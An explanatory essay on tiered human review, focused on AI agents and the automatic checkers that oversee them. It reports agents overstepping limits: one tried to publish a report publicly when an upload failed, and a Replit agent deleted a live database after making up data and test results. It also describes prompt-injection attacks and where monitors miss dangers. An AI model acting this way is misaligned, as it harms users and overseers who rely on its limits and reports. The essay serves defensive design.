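Staff who want to publish quickly can put an item in a lower review tier than it should be in, or split one large action into several small ones. Outsiders can get a forgery into a lower tier by making it look routine. A badly chosen threshold can exempt the riskiest items from review, as Quakebot's reported rule for earthquakes of magnitude 6.0 and above may have done.

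Software should assign the review tier from things it can measure, such as the number of recipients or the value of an order, and apply limits to daily totals as well as single items. Ghanem would have an accountable owner set the limits, independent of the team that builds or runs the system. Random checks also make it risky to put items in the wrong tier deliberately. If auditors check a random 5% of the items in the lowest tier, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 items wrongly placed there. These measures won't stop a forger who knows the limits, so items that outsiders can easily fake need a check on their source even when they look routine.

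People can also misjudge the stakes in good faith. Los Angeles County staff thought they were warning a few communities, but the alert went to nearly 10 million people. It is better to set the review tier by the worst plausible result for that kind of message, and to add a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The federal network could hold for confirmation any alert that would reach far more people than the sender expected. The tier can also change after release. If a routine headline suddenly moves a share price by 10%, software can flag it for an editor to review.

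"When in doubt, review it" is a good rule for news but a bad one for earthquake alerts. Huang and Zhou describe an AI design for emergency departments that errs towards treating cases as more urgent, because sending a critically ill patient to the waiting room is much worse than seeing a healthy one too soon. Each organisation should likewise decide which error it would rather make and set its default accordingly.

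Finally, responsibility can be lost among the people who built the software, chose the threshold and clicked "approve". Ghanem cites the "responsibility gap", in which a learning system's behaviour is so far outside any person's control that it seems unfair to blame anyone. Requiring approval can hide this gap, because the organisation can then blame a reviewer who never had a real chance to catch the error.

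Ghanem separates three roles. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor watches the system and can stop it, and an accountable owner sets the limits and answers for the results. Approval by an operator who lacks the time, information or skill to check an item doesn't count as oversight, so the owner should answer for errors that such an operator misses. The owner also answers for messages that no person approved.

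When two people share a review, each should have a separate job, such as confirming the source or comparing the text and area with the plan. The system can record who checked what and when. Naming an owner won't prevent errors on its own, as Knight Capital's signed certificate showed, but the owner can have a duty to act on specific evidence, such as a falling catch rate or a failed stop drill.

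## What follows for AI agents that send, publish and trade?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions with software tools over many steps. By late 2026 people were using agents to send email, buy things, publish text and place trades. Like a newsroom or a laboratory, an agent's user has to decide which actions to review before they happen, but usually without a record of how often each kind goes wrong.

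### What agents do unprompted

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). When its user isn't working with it, a dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, a dot might spot an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and check the shop's price-match policy. Fortune reported the same day that dots can also send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect.

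In OpenAI's examples, the unprompted work is mostly reading and drafting. The background research uses tools that can't change anything. The dot requests the television refund only after the user approves, and an early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice but sent it only after the tester agreed. Similarly, Mistral AI's agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* sets the same default for agents that companies build, but lets the builder change it.

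Some agents already act with little supervision. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 998,481 actions by its customers' agents. The most autonomous groups included agents that traded cryptocurrency, sent meeting reminders, and watched email for urgent business messages. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A language model classified the actions, and the sample predates dots. The irreversible share is probably much higher among agents whose main job is to send or publish.

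### How an agent differs from a template bot

Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times' earthquake bot, could only put numbers into sentences that a journalist had written. By contrast, Anthropic defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, rather than following a fixed script. That freedom makes an agent more useful, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

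Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company that shows why that matters for publishing. An agent was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check blocked it. An editor could have read the whole report and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in where the agent tried to send it.

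Outsiders can also plant instructions in what an agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI warns that an attacker could trick an agent into taking a password reset code from a user's email and sending it to a malicious website. The company advises against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical factory purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier hides an instruction on its web page to treat a rival's prices as unavailable. The agent then places 40 orders with that supplier at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The agent repeats the mistake until somebody corrects the page or stops it, whereas a clerk who misreads a page usually makes one bad order.

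Errors can also pass from one agent to another, though they don't always grow. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which planted instructions copied themselves from one AI email assistant to the next, and another in which a single planted error led teams of agents to agree on something false. It also cites a study in which false claims and some true information faded as they passed from agent to agent.

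Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover between agents has a 3% chance of losing the user's intention, the chance of losing it rises to 14% over five handovers and 26% over ten. They assumed the 3% figure for illustration and did not measure it.

A company that sends information to another company's agent may have no way to stop that agent. It can retrain or switch off its own agent, but not a customer's agent that has already acted on a false message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

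The largest gap is in the data. A laboratory can test its potassium rules on thousands of potassium results, but an agent's record of editing files is weak evidence of how often it will email the wrong person or approve the wrong refund. Most published measurements come from programming, which suits agents unusually well. Reid and colleagues note that software can check programming work automatically and programming errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it.

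### How often people say yes

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were safe.

In a controlled study, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and partway through each session one of its requests for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, who may refuse such commands more often. That doesn't explain the decline within a session as easily,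 because the testers had little to lose at the start too.

Many users have stopped reading permission requests. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

People look harder at plans than at single commands. When Claude Code proposed a plan before starting, users rejected it 39% of the time, though some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger. A plan shows the user what the agent is trying to do, while a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous fifty. An agent that has to contact 200 customers should therefore show its user the message, the recipient list and the reason for sending it together, instead of asking for 200 approvals.

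People also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for an agent's user, and the last two are approver and observer. Experienced programmers seem to be moving from approver to observer.

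Watching an agent work is a useful safeguard in programming because the user can usually undo a bad edit. It protects much less when the agent sends email, because the message has already gone by the time the user interrupts.

### When software approves the actions

Anthropic's replacement for these requests is auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps.

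Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system checks an agent's actions. Actions that only read information go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the user's project. A fast filter allows or blocks everything else, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the case again with more reasoning. The agent gets an explanation of each block and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person.

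The fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second look reduced that to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| Test of the automatic check | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% missed |
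| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The first three results describe the original version, and the last describes the version of summer 2026. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The same problem would arise with "tell the customers we're sorry", which leaves unclear which customers to contact and whether to offer them money.

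An 11% miss rate is much better than the testers' 86%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. A testing company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's agents in auto mode, and none succeeded. The attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so if repeats tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests, which can't rule out an attack success rate of 4%. Willison also describes an attack that such tests might miss, in which an agent following the instructions for an outside software package runs a harmless-looking program that steals data.

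Automatic checks don't have to interrupt people much. Cursor, which makes another programming tool, reports that about 7% of chats using its automatic reviewer are interrupted at least once. Neither company's figures cover email, purchases or public posts, where a reviewer would need to judge, for example, whether a customer deserves a refund. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

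### How many actions should a person review?

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go unreviewed. Let *a* be that share, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how far errors spread. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than *a* because an error in one unreviewed action can affect others. With β = 1.5 and no reviews, each action does 2.5 times as much harm as it would alone.

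To find the cheapest share, take the slope of T and set it to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0, so a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

If the answer is below 0, a person should review everything. If it is above 1, nobody should review anything.

A review that takes 20 seconds at $30 an hour costs about 17 cents. If one email in 500 goes wrong and a wrong email costs $25, *h* is 5 cents, or 0.3 times the cost of a review. With β = 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is then 78%. If a wrong email costs $100, *h* is 20 cents, which is more than a review costs, so a person should read every email.

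Darapaneni and colleagues work out three cases with β = 1.5. They write that 78% of actions should go unreviewed when the harm per action (*h*) is a third of the review cost (*c*), but 78% is the result for a ratio of 0.3, and exactly a third gives 67%. At a ratio of 0.8, only 8% of actions should go unreviewed, and above 1 none should. They also write that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when harm is below the review cost, but under their own formula the best unreviewed share reaches 100% once *h* falls to a quarter of *c*.

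A more serious problem is that the formula counts no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught everything. If they catch only a share *d* of the harm, and the errors they miss don't spread, the best share becomes

a* = (c − dh) ÷ (2βh)

The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers.

| Harm per action ÷ cost of a review | Best unreviewed share, perfect reviewer | Best unreviewed share, reviewer who catches 13.6% |
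|---|---|---|
| One third | 67% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 37% |
| 2 | 0% | 12% |

Having the weaker reviewer check every action makes sense only when the harm per action is more than about seven times the cost of a review. Dangerous actions should still be checked, but the money would do more good if it were spent on a better check, such as a longer look at fewer actions.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *h* or β for a working agent, so a company can't yet get an answer from the formula. The formula also treats all actions alike, although a company should use different values for drafting a reply and sending a refund. The law can override the result too. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, under which they would require human review of every automated decision with a legal effect on a person, whatever the review costs.

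### When to take control back

The right amount of review can change within an hour, because errors tend to come in clusters. Yan and colleagues describe a programming agent that looked for a file in the wrong place, even though an earlier search had found the file, and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. They also mention a Replit agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, after it had made up data and test results.

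To test whether one error makes another more likely, researchers fitted two kinds of model to two sets of records of AI agents at work. One kind used only the circumstances, such as the project and how long the session had lasted. The other also used the timing of earlier errors, giving the most weight to recent ones, and it predicted new errors better in both sets. The researchers call the result exploratory because one set had only 52 errors in the sessions set aside for testing, and because they had tried other versions of the analysis first.

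As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent normally has a 1% chance of making an error on each action. An error raises that chance by four percentage points, and the increase then halves every ten actions.

| Actions since the last error | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 40 | 1.25% |

If review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2%, a person should check about the next 20 actions after each error and then let the agent continue alone.

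Yan and colleagues have a learning program decide when a person should take over, how closely to check, and when to hand back control. The program is penalized for each handover, which discourages constant switching. In simulations, leaving the person in charge throughout gave the best work at the highest cost, and leaving the agent in charge gave the worst work at the lowest cost. The learned policy fell between them on quality and cost, and scored better overall than either.

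The simulations assume that someone notices each error promptly. A programmer may see a failed test within seconds, but a company may not hear about a wrong email until the customer complains a week later. For agents that send messages, the signal to take over should therefore be one software can detect at once, such as a bounced email, a blocked action, or two messages that contradict each other.

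### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model is fast enough, as auto mode shows. What matters more is whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem measures this with the ratio described earlier, called the coincident-failure ratio, which divides the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. Behind it is a simple formula:

errors that get through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

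The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for its reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an agent's messages are easy and half are hard, and that it makes errors in 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. The reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy messages and 70% in hard ones, so it would miss 40% of errors planted equally in both. If the failures were independent, 2% of messages would go out wrong. The actual figure would be 3.2%, or 1.6 times as many, because most of the agent's errors are in the messages where the reviewer is weakest.

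Evidence is growing that models share errors. Ghanem cites a study in which nine leading models wrote about 331,000 programs. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Other research found that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own writing, and that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Using a reviewing model from another company helps less than it might seem, because both models may have learned from the same public text. Ghanem notes, however, that nobody has directly measured shared errors across models that write, defend and test the same software.

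People also miss some of the same dangers that machines miss. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' failures had been independent of the software's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught only 6, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. Adding these reviewers to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

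A checker can be more independent of the agent if it receives different information. Anthropic's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach it. When Anthropic added the missing material, the checker did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The checker still can't verify the facts in a message, because it doesn't receive their sources.

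Fixed rules are even more independent than a second model. A program that compares a refund amount with the original payment can't repeat a language model's misreading of the customer's email. A second model is most useful for judgements that can't be written as rules, such as whether a reply answers the question.

### Limits, delays, stops and audits

Spending and sending limits are easy to adapt from trading, as long as they sit outside the agent, where planted text can't change them. The limit in the purchasing example applied only to single orders. If all 40 orders were for the full 50,000 rupees, the factory overpaid by about 333,000 rupees without exceeding the limit. A rule that held any order priced more than 10% above the last price paid would have stopped the first of these orders, much as a laboratory holds a result that differs too much from the patient's last one. If the price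 rule had failed, a daily review would have limited the loss to roughly 17,000 rupees, assuming two orders per working day.

Delayed sending is easy to add to email. If each message waits five minutes in an outbox, the user can cancel it, and software can hold the whole queue if the agent has written to 200 people when it normally writes to five. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the outbox during those five minutes. It suits an apology to a customer but not a trade on an earnings report, where even a five-second delay can remove much of the profit.

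Stop controls are harder to copy, because their value depends on how much an agent can do before the stop takes effect. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that sends an email every ten seconds would send three or four more in that time. Knight Capital's faulty router made roughly 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made about 50,000 more and lost another $6 million. A trading agent therefore needs limits that act on each order, with the central stop as a backup. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the halt order, and Knight's staff spent most of their time working out what was wrong.

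The control that stops the model should also cancel scheduled posts and unfilled orders, withdraw the agent's access to email and payment accounts, and stop any other agents it has given tasks to. Otherwise, the agent's work can continue after the model stops.

Financial regulators already require several of these controls. The SEC's market access rule and the EU's RTS 6 apply to orders that trading software sends, including software based on a language model, so the order limits in both rules and the kill switch in RTS 6 cover trading agents too. But the yearly review of controls that the SEC requires may be too infrequent for an agent whose model may change every few months.

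Audits like those in laboratories also work for AI agents, but only for actions they perform often. A company could have the agent draft messages, let staff send them, and count how many went out unchanged. As in the laboratory example, it takes 299 error-free items to show an error rate below 1%. An agent that drafts 30 delivery updates a day would reach that number in ten days, but one that drafts two press statements a week would need almost three years. The company should also restart the count whenever it changes the model, so press statements would never qualify for automatic release on this evidence, and a person should keep approving them.

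### An agent that issues outage notices

A hypothetical company processes card payments for 40,000 shops. When its service fails, the shops want to know quickly so they can ask for cash. The company's AI agent reads its monitoring data and can post to its public status page and email the shops.

The agent may need to send several kinds of message during one failure, and they need different amounts of review. The table applies the earlier comparison of review and automatic release to three of these kinds, using invented values. The reviewer catches 80% of false notices, never blocks a true one, and costs 2 units per notice.

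| Notice | Chance it is true | Value if true; harm if false | Value left after review | Release at once | Review first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some card payments are failing" | 95% | 100; 300 | 60% | 80 | 52 | Release |
| Cause, based on the agent's first diagnosis | 80% | 20; 1,000 | 90% | −184 | −27.6 | Send nothing |
| Cause, once engineers have found it | 98% | 20; 1,000 | 90% | −0.4 | 11.6 | Review |

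The first notice should go out automatically because it would lose 40% of its value during a ten-minute wait for an engineer. If an engineer is already watching and can approve it within about two and a half minutes, waiting is worthwhile. Explaining the cause is less urgent and more dangerous to get wrong, since a false statement about a security breach or a supplier could lead to lawsuits.

The first notice can be a template with blanks for the affected service, the start time and the time of the next update, so a language model doesn't need to write it. An example is "Some card payments have been failing since 14:02. We are investigating and will post again by 14:25." The agent works out which service is failing. Software should post the notice only if a test payment from outside the company's network has failed and the number of successful payments has dropped. These two signals should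 travel over separate links so that one broken connection can't produce both.

The agent can use the number of complaints from shops, but it shouldn't read their text while it prepares a notice, because somebody could hide instructions there. Somebody could also send thousands of false complaints to make the company announce a failure that never happened. The test payment guards against this.

The company can then set the remaining limits on what the agent may do. The agent may post one notice to the status page every 20 minutes and email only the shops whose payments have failed. A person must approve anything that mentions a cause, stolen data, compensation or a time for the repair. Posting the first notice also triggers a call to the engineer on duty. If two notices contradict each other, the agent stops and the engineer takes over.

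A person should also approve the notice that the problem is over. A false one would send shops back to cards while payments were still failing, causing queues at the till. Waiting five minutes for an engineer to confirm that test payments work would do little harm, because most shops can keep taking cash for that long.

The agent that should announce a payment outage might fail together with the payment service, for example if both run in a data centre that loses power. A small separate program, hosted elsewhere, should post the template if test payments have failed for five minutes and no notice has appeared.

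Before switching on automatic posting, the company should replay past failures through the agent, along with false alarms, broken sensors and complaints that contain planted instructions, to replace the invented 95% with a measured figure. The envelope will still need changes after launch. OpenAI sells a service, Presence, that lets a company decide what its agent can do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. A second OpenAI agent then uses real sessions to propose improvements, which staff can test and approve. Staff should look hardest at proposals that would let the agent send more without approval, because a model that missed a risk while doing the job may miss it again when proposing a new rule.

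Some shops will have their own agents, which might read a failure notice and switch to another payment company within seconds. A false notice would then drive shops to competitors before anyone could correct it, so the assumed harm of 300 might be far too low. The company could reduce that risk by marking the first notice as unconfirmed in a machine-readable field and telling shops to have their agents wait for confirmation before switching.
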